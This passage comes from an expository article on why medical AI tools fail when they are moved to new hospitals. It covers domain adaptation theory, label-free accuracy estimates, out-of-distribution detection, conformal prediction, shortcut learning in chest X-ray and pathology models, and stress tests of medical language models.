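The distance d measures how much the rate of disagreement between two models of that type can differ between the source and the target. Two models might disagree about 4% of patients at the source and 9% at the target, a gap of 5 percentage points, and d is twice the largest such gap for any pair of models. Investigators can estimate d from unlabelled data because counting disagreements does not require knowing which model is right. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating a closely related distance by training a classifier to tell the two hospitals' data apart. The fewer mistakes the classifier makes, the greater the distance.

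To prove the bound, let h* be the model with the lowest combined source and target error. Whenever h is wrong about a target patient, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the models' rate of disagreement at the target. That rate is at most ½d higher than their rate of disagreement at the source. When they disagree about a source patient, at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement at the source is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the source and target errors of h*. If the source error of h is 2%, ½d is 5% and λ is 3%, the target error of h is at most 10%.

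A hospital cannot calculate λ in advance, because it includes the error of h* at the target, and counting errors requires true diagnoses. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that measuring this term usually takes at least some labelled target data. Ben-David and colleagues are mainly interested in cases where λ is small, such as spam filtering, where users largely agree on what counts as spam. Hospitals agree less about which patients have sepsis. If two hospitals had identical patients but classified 10% of them differently, every model would be wrong about those patients at one hospital or the other, so λ would be at least 10% even though the distance d would be zero.

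The bound can also be too loose to be useful. If each hospital's scanner leaves a recognisable trace, some model can probably tell which hospital every image came from, and ½d may reach 100%. The bound then allows any error rate, even if the trace makes no difference to the diagnosis.

### Identical images, different diagnoses

A small example shows why we cannot determine a model's accuracy from unlabelled data. Suppose a model flags a patient as sick exactly when the X-ray shows a certain shadow. Hospital A has confirmed all its diagnoses, and its figures match those of the earlier clinic where 20% of patients had the disease. Of its 1,000 patients, 260 have the shadow, of whom 180 are sick, and 740 do not, of whom 20 are sick. The model wrongly flags 80 healthy patients and misses 20 sick ones, so it is wrong about 10% of patients. Hospital B supplies 1,000 X-rays without diagnoses, and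 500 of them show the shadow.

Several explanations could account for the change in the X-rays. The probability of disease given a shadow may be the same at both hospitals, so that P(Y|X) is stable. The disease may be more common at B but produce shadows as often as at A, so that P(X|Y) is stable. Or B may have the same mix of patients as A but a scanner that produces shadows in healthy lungs. The table gives the results for hospital B, rounded to whole patients.

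| | P(Y\|X) is stable | P(X\|Y) is stable | Scanner adds shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 346 | 450 | 180 |
| False alarms | 154 | 50 | 320 |
| Missed cases | 14 | 50 | 20 |
| Correct all-clears | 486 | 450 | 480 |
| All outputs that are wrong | 17% | 10% | 34% |
| Flags that are wrong | 31% | 10% | 64% |
| All-clears that are wrong | 2.7% | 10% | 4% |

With a threshold of 3%, clinicians at B could stop checking all-clears if P(Y|X) is stable, but not under the other two explanations. They cannot tell from the 1,000 X-rays which explanation is true.

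Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without restrictions on the model, its accuracy at a new site can be determined only if the available data and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible P(Y|X) there. No single method of estimating accuracy therefore works for every kind of shift. For example, a method that is right when P(Y|X) is stable can be wrong when P(X|Y) is stable instead.

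Either assumption makes an estimate possible. If P(Y|X) is stable, investigators can reweight hospital A's patients to resemble B's. Shadows are 500/260, or 1.92, times as common at B, so each patient at A with a shadow counts 1.92 times and each patient without one counts 500/740, or 0.68, times. After reweighting, the 80 false alarms at A become 154 and the 20 missed cases become 14. If P(X|Y) is stable, investigators first solve for the prevalence p at B. The model flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.5, which gives p = 50%, and they can then calculate the error counts from p.

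Reweighting also requires every kind of patient at B to occur at A. If A treats only adults, reweighting its data cannot make up for the missing children. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a stable P(Y|X) alone does not guarantee that a model can be trained successfully for the target without target labels. The two sets of inputs must also be similar, and some model must do well on both. They describe pairs of tasks that look the same in the available data, but reweighting the training sample greatly improves the model in one and badly harms it in the other.

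When the assumptions hold, unlabelled data can still replace many of the labelled cases in some settings, as Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*. But even under strong assumptions, the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, which is discouraging for medical images.

Many of the imaging methods that Su and colleagues survey use unlabelled data differently, training a network so that its internal features have the same distribution at both hospitals. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues) gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the source error is low, but the model still fails at the target. The two-hospital example suggests how this can happen. If half of the 1,000 patients at B are sick, and training forces the model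 to flag 26% of all patients there, as it does at A, it must miss at least 240 of the 500 sick patients.

### Accuracy estimates without diagnoses

Developers have nevertheless built tools that estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. Most use the model's confidence, typically the probability it assigns to its preferred answer. Garg and colleagues' method starts with labelled source data. If the model is wrong on 10% of those cases, investigators find the confidence level below which 10% of them fall. They then estimate the error rate at the new site as the share of its cases below that level. This works if the model becomes less confident as it makes more mistakes.

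*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a recent tool of this kind. MOVAL combines several measures of confidence and adjusts confidence separately for each diagnosis, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. The team tested it on 197 shifts in three classification tasks, one using skin lesions from seven outside collections and two using everyday photographs. On average, its estimate of accuracy was off by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 4.86 for the best existing method. Its estimates of sensitivity were off by 15.84 points and its estimates of precision by 24.10.

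These errors make the estimates too inaccurate to use in deciding whether to stop checking. A three-point error in the accuracy estimate is as large as the 3% threshold itself, and the estimate of precision, which clinicians need to judge flags, is much less accurate. On a purely medical task, outlining brain lesions and prostates in three-dimensional scans, the estimate of sensitivity was off by 10.43 points. Li and colleagues also used different combinations of estimators for different tasks and measures, which may make the results look better than they are.

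Ranking models is easier than estimating how accurate any one of them is. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranks six chest X-ray models for a new hospital without using that hospital's diagnoses. In the best case, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.943, which means that one pair of neighbouring models was swapped. A hospital could use such a ranking to decide which models to test first, but the top-ranked model might still be too inaccurate to use.

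*Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization* estimates how much a model depends on shortcuts that arise from the way its data were collected. Its predictions of accuracy on outside datasets were, on average, within 4% of the measured values. That average does not limit the error at any one hospital, and the estimate can only reflect shortcuts that leave traces in the available data.

### Marking which relations may change

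Choosing between the assumptions requires knowing how the data were produced. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Because the inputs differ, investigators reweight the data, but performance hardly improves. They later find that the two hospitals use different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient. They should have calibrated the measurements instead. Similarly, a model trained on body mass index measured in a clinic may make errors if patients at another site report their own weight.

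A causal diagram shows such knowledge with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Subbaswamy and colleagues use a version called a selection diagram, in which square nodes point to whatever may differ between hospitals. They call a predictor stable if it does not depend on these nodes.

Their example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, makes cancer more likely and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin. How readily they prescribe it varies between hospitals, and the diagram shows this with a square node pointing to aspirin.

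Some invented numbers show the effect. Half the patients smoke, and 10% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers have cancer, or 6% overall. Aspirin halves the chance of chest pain, from 80% to 40% in patients with cancer and from 20% to 10% in the others. At a hospital that gives aspirin only to smokers, a patient who takes it and has chest pain has cancer with probability

(0.10 × 0.4) / (0.10 × 0.4 + 0.90 × 0.1) = 31%

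At a hospital that gives aspirin to everyone, the probability is

(0.06 × 0.4) / (0.06 × 0.4 + 0.94 × 0.1) = 20%

A model trained at the first hospital would overestimate the risk for such patients at the second. Dropping aspirin from the inputs does not solve the problem, because prescribing also affects how many patients have chest pain. The probability of cancer given pain alone is 16% at the first hospital and 20% at the second. Dropping both inputs leaves a tool that assigns everyone a risk of 6%.

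Subbaswamy and colleagues propose graph surgery, a method that calculates the risk as if the prescription had nothing to do with smoking. It combines the overall frequency of cancer with the probability of pain given cancer and aspirin, neither of which depends on prescribing habits. The result is 20% at both hospitals. But the true risk at the first hospital is 31%, and the stable tool understates it because it achieves stability by ignoring the link between prescriptions and smoking there.

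The guarantee also depends on the diagram being right. If the second hospital has more smokers, and therefore more cancer, the calculation goes wrong because the diagram had no square node pointing to smoking. When Subbaswamy and colleagues tried graph surgery on real data whose true diagram they did not know, it performed about as well as methods that use no diagram. Butler and colleagues recommend causal diagrams but concede that diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete, and that changes in workflow, policy targets or professional norms may be hard to represent in them. They claim a more modest benefit, which is that developers can use even a rough diagram to identify which inputs to distrust before any failure occurs. For example, some dermatologists draw on the skin around suspicious lesions, and a developer who knows that this habit varies can paint over the marks in the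 training images.

### Models that tie on the test set

Even without a change in the data, a held-out test may not distinguish a model that will work elsewhere from one that will not. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google called this problem underspecification. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models that read retinal photographs scored almost the same on ordinary test images, but their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

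The earlier Covid X-ray example shows how ties arise. If a hospital X-rays all its severe cases lying down and all its mild cases standing, a model that relies on the lungs and a model that relies on the patient's position can both reach 98% accuracy. Which one the developer gets may depend on chance. The adaptation bound gives both models the same guarantee, because they have the same source error and because d and λ depend on the type of model, not on the particular one.

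Comparing tied models on unlabelled data gives a lower limit on their average error rate. If two models answer yes or no and disagree about 10% of a new hospital's patients, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their error rates must average at least 5%. This is one of the few firm conclusions that unlabelled data allow. The actual average may be higher, because even two models that agree about every patient may have learned the same shortcut and make the same errors.

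### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

If nobody can guarantee a model's accuracy everywhere, the next best thing is a system that detects the cases it is likely to get wrong, as Grote's condition requires. Out-of-distribution detection looks for inputs unlike the training data. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*, Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) tested three detectors that can be added to a trained model.

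The Mahalanobis detector records the average of the network's internal features for each diagnosis and how the features vary together. It measures how far a new case lies from the nearest diagnosis, giving more weight to deviations in directions where the training cases varied little. The Gram detector records the range of correlations between features for each diagnosis and adds up how far a new case falls outside these ranges. The energy detector uses only the network's final scores, combining them into one number that tends to separate familiar from unfamiliar cases.

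All three need a cut-off. For the Gram and energy detectors, Park and colleagues set it so that 95% of familiar cases pass. A department that reads 200 scans a day would therefore refer about ten of them to a human even if nothing had changed.

Park and colleagues' study shows why a filter for unfamiliar data is useful. A skin-lesion classifier labelled every photograph in a collection of faces as a vascular lesion, and its accuracy fell from 92% on familiar images to 74% on another collection of skin images. A lung-sound classifier's accuracy fell from 78.5% to 2.1% on recordings from a different stethoscope. Park and colleagues report that detectors identified unfamiliar data with over 95% accuracy in most cases.

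That figure measures how well the detectors recognised which dataset a case came from, not how well they recognised errors. The skin classifier still classified 74% of the second collection correctly, so a detector that rejected the whole collection would send many correct answers back for human reading. Accepting a case that the classifier gets wrong is more dangerous. The Covid classifier in Vandenburgh's example cannot tell Covid from SARS, and if its internal features are the same for both diseases, a detector that relies on those features will treat a SARS patient as an ordinary case of Covid.

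### Abstention and prediction sets

In selective prediction, a model abstains when its confidence is low rather than when a case is unfamiliar. Suppose that, on 1,000 labelled patients, a model is wrong about 6 of the 600 cases in which it is most confident, 15 of the next 250 and 39 of the last 150. If it answers every case, its error rate is 6%. If it abstains on the last 150, it gets 21 of 850 answers wrong, or 2.5%, which meets the 3% threshold if we ignore sampling error.

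The developer then uses the confidence level that separates the last 150 patients from the others as a fixed threshold for future cases. The 2.5% error rate will hold only if future patients come from the same distribution. At another hospital, the model could still abstain on 15% of cases while its confident answers were wrong far more often, so the abstention rate would not reveal the problem.

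Conformal prediction instead returns a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the set includes the true one. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. Collect n labelled patients whom the developer did not use for training.
2. Give each a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis, so that a high score means the model did badly.
3. Choose the tolerated failure rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
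4. For a new patient, include every diagnosis to which the model assigns a probability of at least 1 − q.

With 99 patients and α = 10%, q is the 90th lowest score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives a patient probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.35 for heart failure and 0.10 for a blood clot, the set is "pneumonia or heart failure".

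Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α, however poor the model is. The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the n calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to arrive in any order. With 99 calibration patients and α = 0.1, the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but a patient from another hospital is generally not exchangeable with the first hospital's patients. Li and colleagues note that conformal guarantees depend on exchangeability or some relaxation of it, and do not measure the model's underlying performance.

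Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all patients, so the earlier program that reports "no cancer" on every mammogram would meet a 90% guarantee. The guarantee also does not apply separately to patients whose sets contain a single diagnosis, whose results clinicians would be most tempted not to check. If 500 of 1,000 patients receive a single diagnosis, all 100 permitted failures could be among them, which would make 20% of the single diagnoses wrong. Whether clinicians use such sets well is a separate question that requires experiments.

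Developers can partly repair the guarantee under the same assumptions as before. If they calculate q separately for each diagnosis, the 90% applies to both sick and healthy patients, and it still holds when prevalence changes, as long as P(X|Y) is stable. If P(Y|X) is stable, they can instead weight the n patients to resemble those at the new hospital. When neither is stable, as with the scanner that adds shadows, neither repair works.

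### Errors that stay confident

Out-of-distribution detectors, abstention rules, prediction sets and label-free accuracy estimates compute their results from the patient's data, X. If P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not, as in the earlier vaccine example, their results stay the same. The same is true when the definition of a label changes. Butler and colleagues point out that Covid-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model could still assign the old label with full confidence to familiar-looking patients after the correct label had changed.

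Shortcuts cause confident errors too. The model that infers severity from position will confidently rate a mildly ill patient as severely ill if the patient is lying down. A detector that examines one image at a time would probably give no warning, because the training data included many patients in that position. A drift alarm, which compares whole batches of inputs, might show that more patients than usual were lying down, but not whether the model's answers were wrong as a result.

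Confirmed diagnoses from the new hospital can reveal all these errors, and the number needed is not enormous. Suppose the hospital picks 900 of its patients at random, establishes their diagnoses independently of the tool, and finds the tool wrong about 18 of them. The error rate is 2%, with a 95% upper limit just under 3%. Because the sample comes from its own patients, the hospital doesn't have to assume anything about how they differ from those in the training data, but it does have to assume that future patients will resemble the 900. To apply the threshold separately to flags and all-clears, it would need about 900 of each, which can take a long time to collect if the tool raises few flags.

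## Controlled tests of models on altered or unfamiliar data

Comparing a tool's output with confirmed diagnoses shows how often it is wrong at a hospital, but rarely why. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a Covid detector with an AUROC of 0.76 on chest X-rays from the collection that supplied its training data. Its AUROC was 0.67 on a second set of 5,893 patients from the same institution. The second set ran eleven months later into the pandemic, when the virus, the treatments and the patients had changed, so the drop alone does not identify a cause.

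In a controlled test, investigators keep the model fixed, change one thing in the data and measure how the output changes. Since everything else is the same, that change must have caused any difference in the output. In a variant, they alter one feature of the training data, repeat the same training procedure and compare the resulting models.

Both designs are limited because the investigators choose the change. A model can pass every test and still fail on a change that nobody tried. The results also do not show how often the change occurs in clinics. In the earlier calculation, a 10% chance of a shift that raised the error rate to 20% made checking worthwhile. A controlled test can help estimate the 20% error rate but not the 10% chance of the shift.

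### Pneumonia models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, wrote that nobody had assessed whether neural networks for radiology worked on data from outside hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The team's software also applied a looser standard to Mount Sinai images, counting pneumonia as present if the radiologist had mentioned it as a possibility.

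A network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. With thresholds set to catch at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set, false alarms rose from 29 to 77 per hundred X-rays without pneumonia.

The pooled AUROC of 0.931 was misleading. The network's AUROC was only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The AUROC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without, and pooling the hospitals' data created many pairs that were easy to rank. In 73% of the pooled pairs, the image with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and the one without came from the NIH, so a program given only the hospital would rank them correctly. In another 25%, both images came from the same hospital, and the program would be right half the time. It would be wrong in the remaining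 2%. Its AUROC would therefore be about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a program, which ignored the X-rays, and measured 0.861.

A separate network, trained to identify the hospital each image came from, was right about 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have solved the problem, because when NIH images were divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

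This showed only that a pneumonia model could use the hospital as a shortcut. To test whether one would, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the sets differed only in how those cases were divided between the hospitals. The team trained a network on each set in the same way.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at the two training hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
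|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test images. The more the hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, the better a network did on its own test images. This happened whichever hospital had more pneumonia, so the cause was the imbalance rather than something specific to Mount Sinai. A developer who chose among the five networks by AUROC on held-out data would have picked the one that did worst in Indiana.

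The evidence that the shortcut hurt performance on the Indiana images is weaker than the evidence that the networks used it. All four unbalanced networks had a lower AUROC on these images than the balanced network. But only 39 of the images showed pneumonia, and the 95% intervals for the most unbalanced network (0.552 to 0.730) and the balanced one (0.645 to 0.819) overlap.

A hospital that trains a tool only on its own patients can have the same problem. An earlier version of the paper, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, describes a network that correctly distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department in all 6,254 X-rays. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed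 this only after looking through the images. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the ward images and 32.8% of the emergency images, so the make of the machine was correlated with the diagnosis. If the hospital later moved a Fujifilm machine to a ward, a tool that relied on this correlation would underestimate the risk there, even if it had passed a local validation the year before.

### Covid detectors and what they responded to

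In 2020, many teams announced programs that could detect Covid-19 on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt such programs and investigated what they had learned (*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, 2021). They suspected a problem because many developers had taken all their Covid images from one source and all their other images from another. Janizek calls this worst-case confounding (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021). Any visible difference between the two sources then predicts the diagnosis perfectly in the training data, so a network can succeed by learning to recognise the source.

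DeGrave describes the experiments most fully in his dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). The team assembled two datasets. The first imitated the published work. Its Covid cases came from a collection of 408 X-rays taken largely from journal articles and websites, and its negative cases were the 112,120 NIH images that Zech and colleagues had used. The second came entirely from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 Covid images from several hospitals and 96,270 earlier images from one hospital.

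The team first trained networks on one dataset and tested them on both. Networks trained on the first dataset had an average AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The team says that the networks trained on the first dataset lost half of their performance, meaning that their AUROC above the chance level of 0.5 fell from 0.492 to 0.26. This does not mean that they made half as many correct diagnoses.

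The team then tried to rule out other explanations for the drop. It persisted with simpler networks and with designs that other teams had created specifically for Covid. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some infected patients may have had normal-looking lungs. But the drop also persisted when the team counted Spanish patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of Covid on the X-ray.

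Next, the team made saliency maps, the highlighting explanations described earlier. Some highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for Covid.

In the fourth step, the team trained a generative adversarial network to alter X-rays so that Covid images resembled negative ones and vice versa. The network made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed text markers and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original detectors usually assigned the altered images to the opposite group. This showed that the alterations included most of the features the detectors used, but it didn't show how much each one mattered.

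The team therefore edited single features by hand. They took one X-ray from a patient with Covid and one from a patient without it, and swapped the left-right markers, leaving the lungs unchanged. The detector outputs log odds, which can be converted to a probability. For the patient without Covid, the output rose from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one in a million to almost 50%. For the patient with Covid, it fell from 10.00 to 4.37. That is a large change in log odds, but it lowers the probability only from 99.995% to about 99%, so the detector would still have called the image positive.

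Pasting anything into an image might disturb a network, so the team also exchanged 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. None lowered the output for the Covid patient as much as the marker did, and only four raised the output for the other patient as much. In a similar edit, the team moved a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where shoulders tended to appear in Covid images. This raised the log odds of Covid by about 6.5, but the probability was still below 1%. The team repeated both edits on a random sample of X-rays and confirmed that the detectors used these shortcuts across the dataset.

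As DeGrave recounts, Gianluca Maguolo and Loris Nanni had removed the signs of Covid from X-rays in 2020 by leaving only the borders visible, and their networks still performed well. This showed that the borders contained enough information to separate the datasets. The edited images also showed that detectors trained on whole X-rays used this kind of information.

### Shortcuts that survive a change of hospital

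Some shortcuts fail at a new hospital, while others still work. In the first dataset, X-rays taken from front to back made up 40% of the NIH images and 26% of the collection that supplied the Covid cases. In the Spanish data, the corresponding shares were 4.7% and 58.1%. A detector that had learned to associate this view with the absence of Covid would be misled by the Spanish data. But men were more likely than women to have Covid in both datasets, and some differences in patient positioning also appeared in both. A detector could infer a patient's sex from the X-ray, rate men as higher risk and gain accuracy in both datasets without recognising any sign of Covid.

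DeGrave and colleagues showed that this was feasible by retraining their networks to predict the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray. The networks achieved AUROCs of at least 0.949, even on the dataset they had not trained on. The team concluded that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a model relies on signs of disease. A model that relies on other features could pass external validation and still fail Vandenburgh's safety condition.

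The team also estimates that real signs of Covid account for only a minority of the detectors' performance. They reason that about half of that performance disappeared on outside data, and that shortcuts that happened to work there too explain part of the rest. This estimate is less secure than the results of the edits, because the detectors may also have become worse at reading the lungs themselves when the equipment changed. The fall in AUROC does not separate that loss from the loss of shortcuts.

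The audit also shows that a few explanations provide little reassurance. Several teams had published saliency maps for one to three X-rays and reported no sign of shortcuts in their Covid detectors. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may seem to behave well on a handful of images, and problems become clear only after looking at many. DeGrave thought it safe to assume that doctors rarely or never used these detectors on patients, since they usually diagnosed Covid with a laboratory test. At least one detector, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, but it was unclear whether they used it for care or only for research.

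### Attempts to train the shortcuts away

The same experiments tested three remedies. The first was augmentation, or randomly altering the training images so that a network learns to ignore the alterations. When these included flipping and rotating the X-rays, the AUROC on outside data went from 0.76 to 0.79 for networks trained on the first dataset and from 0.70 to 0.69 for those trained on the Spanish one. Neither change was statistically significant. This is understandable because a rotated Covid image still comes from a different source than a rotated negative image.

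The second remedy was to crop every image to its central 75%, which removed text markers near the edges. Cropping brought no improvement, even though the edits had shown that the markers mattered. DeGrave's explanation is that the images contained many redundant shortcuts, so a network that could not use one could learn another, such as the size of the lungs relative to the image or the overall brightness.

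The team built a third dataset in which Covid and negative images came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the earlier Spanish dataset, networks trained on it had an AUROC of 0.80 on the first dataset, up from 0.70. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek contrasted this gain with the limited effect of new network designs. He and DeGrave recommended that every hospital contributing to such a study supply both positive and negative cases.

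An AUROC of 0.80 is still far below the 0.99 that had made the original detectors look ready for use, and the saliency maps still showed some attention to shortcuts. The score may also be inflated, because the test dataset had its own worst-case confounding. A shortcut learned from the Spanish images would have raised the score if it also happened to distinguish journal images from NIH images.

Developers can also look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes "detectives", networks that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as sharpness or contrast. If a detective can separate the Covid images from the others, with an AUROC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer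 scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. A clean result would not rule out shortcuts that no detective was built to detect, such as a difference in how patients were positioned.

Some remedies, such as the method described earlier of matching a network's internal features across hospitals, cannot work under worst-case confounding. If all the sick patients come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from the other, removing every difference between the hospitals also removes the difference between sick and healthy. Su and colleagues conclude from their survey of medical imaging that improvements become more limited as developers have less information about the new site. Their most restrictive category is domain generalization, in which developers have no data from the site, as when a manufacturer sells to a hospital it has never worked with.

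### Stains, scanners and ink

Pathologists stain tissue before examining it, and the colours vary with the laboratory's chemicals, procedures and scanner. Camelyon17, a public collection of lymph-node slides from five Dutch hospitals, has become a standard test of whether models can cope with this variation. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) includes a version in which developers train a model to recognise tumour tissue on small patches of slides from three hospitals, then test it on patches from a hospital it has not seen. The standard models did well on new patches from the training hospitals but much worse on those from the unseen hospital. Their results at the unseen hospital also varied considerably between training runs that differed only in their random numbers, as with the tied models described earlier.

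Hospitals differ in more than their stains, so the drop in accuracy does not show that colour caused it. In 2023, Irena Gao and colleagues tested the effect of colour more directly by randomly varying the stain colours during training without changing the tissue structure. Accuracy at the unseen hospital improved. The contrast with the Covid experiment suggests that augmentation works when it varies the feature that differs between hospitals, so developers need to know what that feature is.

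Developers now often begin with a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general features from a very large collection of images and needs relatively little further training for a particular task. Edwin de Jong and colleagues compared publicly available pathology foundation models in 2025 and found that, despite their varied training, their internal features still strongly reflected the medical centre that had supplied a slide. This does not by itself make a diagnosis wrong, but a diagnostic tool trained on those features could use the centre as a shortcut. The lung biomarker program described at the beginning was also built on a foundation model, and it coped better with a change of scanner than with a change of hospital, so passing a scanner test is weak evidence that a tool will cope with a change of laboratory.

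The clearest way to isolate a device's effect is to keep both the patient and the model fixed. For example, a laboratory can scan the same glass slide on two machines, so that any difference in the output comes from the scanning. DeGrave recounts a similar experiment on a skin cancer detection program approved for sale in Europe. Dermatologists compared the program's outputs for the same skin before and after they drew on it with gentian violet, a dye surgeons use to mark skin, and found that the program relied partly on the markings.

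A result like this is useful to a clinic. Staff can photograph the lesion before marking it, and they can scrutinise the output more closely if the patient arrives with ink already on the skin. They can do this without knowing why the program responds to ink. The test did not measure how often the program is right about unmarked lesions, so it gives staff no reason to check those less.

### Altered questions for language models

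Developers of medical language models often report scores on licensing-exam questions, which describe a patient and offer several answers. *A roadmap for medical large language models* (Sha, Yu and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness and distribution shift among six main obstacles to using these models in clinics. Most of the models learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. This makes them fluent, but the review warns that it may also make them brittle when a case involves uncertainty or several steps of reasoning. The usual scoring also tends to count all mistakes equally, although falsely reassuring a patient or leaving out a finding may do far more harm than other errors.

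Investigators can reword an exam question without changing the medicine, in which case the model's answer should stay the same. They can also change the question so that a different answer becomes correct, and the model should then change its answer. A test that uses only rewording is incomplete, because a model that always chose option B would pass it.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. A model that worked out the diagnosis should still answer correctly, while one that relied on familiar pairings of symptoms and answers would tend to choose a wrong option. All six models tested (DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3) became less accurate. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which are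 designed to reason at length before answering, lost the least accuracy.

The new wording may also make a question harder for someone who understands the medicine. A test-taker can sometimes answer the original question just by recognising the correct diagnosis, but has to reject every alternative to choose "None of the other answers". Comparing models with doctors on the same altered questions would show how much of the drop comes from this extra difficulty.

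In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues at Microsoft removed the images from questions that included them. Their models included GPT-5, which is newer than any in Bedi and colleagues' experiment. The models often still chose the correct answer. This can be legitimate if the text contains enough information, but it means that the score does not measure how well a model reads images. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 60 without them. The images added a net 20 correct answers, so a radiologist should not take the 80% as evidence of how well the model reads scans.

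Both experiments used exam questions, while hospital notes are longer and sometimes contain mistakes. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai planted false medical statements in such notes and gave nine language models more than a million prompts in all. The models often accepted the false statements. A clinician can't catch this kind of error by comparing the model's summary with the note, as they could with a fact the model invented. If a discharge note wrongly says that a patient has no drug allergies and the summary repeats it, the clinician would have to ask the patient or consult another record to find the mistake.

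The experiment measures what happens when a note contains a false statement, but not how often notes contain one. If, for example, 2% of notes contained a serious error and a model repeated half of those errors, 1% of its summaries would be wrong for this reason. That would be below the 3% threshold used earlier, but the threshold would be lower for more harmful errors and would also have to allow for all the other mistakes a summary can contain.

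Test results for language models become outdated quickly because developers replace the models often. A hospital cannot assume that a newer model has kept or lost the weaknesses of GPT-4o or GPT-5. But investigators can reuse the altered questions and notes to test each new version before clinicians adopt it, provided that the developer has not used them for training.

Marinka Zitnik's group at Harvard Medical School uses the term "contextual errors" for answers that seem medically reasonable but do not suit the specialty, the place or the patient's circumstances. For example, a model might recommend a drug that is standard elsewhere but unavailable in the patient's country, or treatment at a hospital the patient cannot reach. Rewording a question would not reveal such errors. A controlled test would instead keep the medical description fixed, change only the country or the patient's situation,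 and check whether the advice changed as it should.

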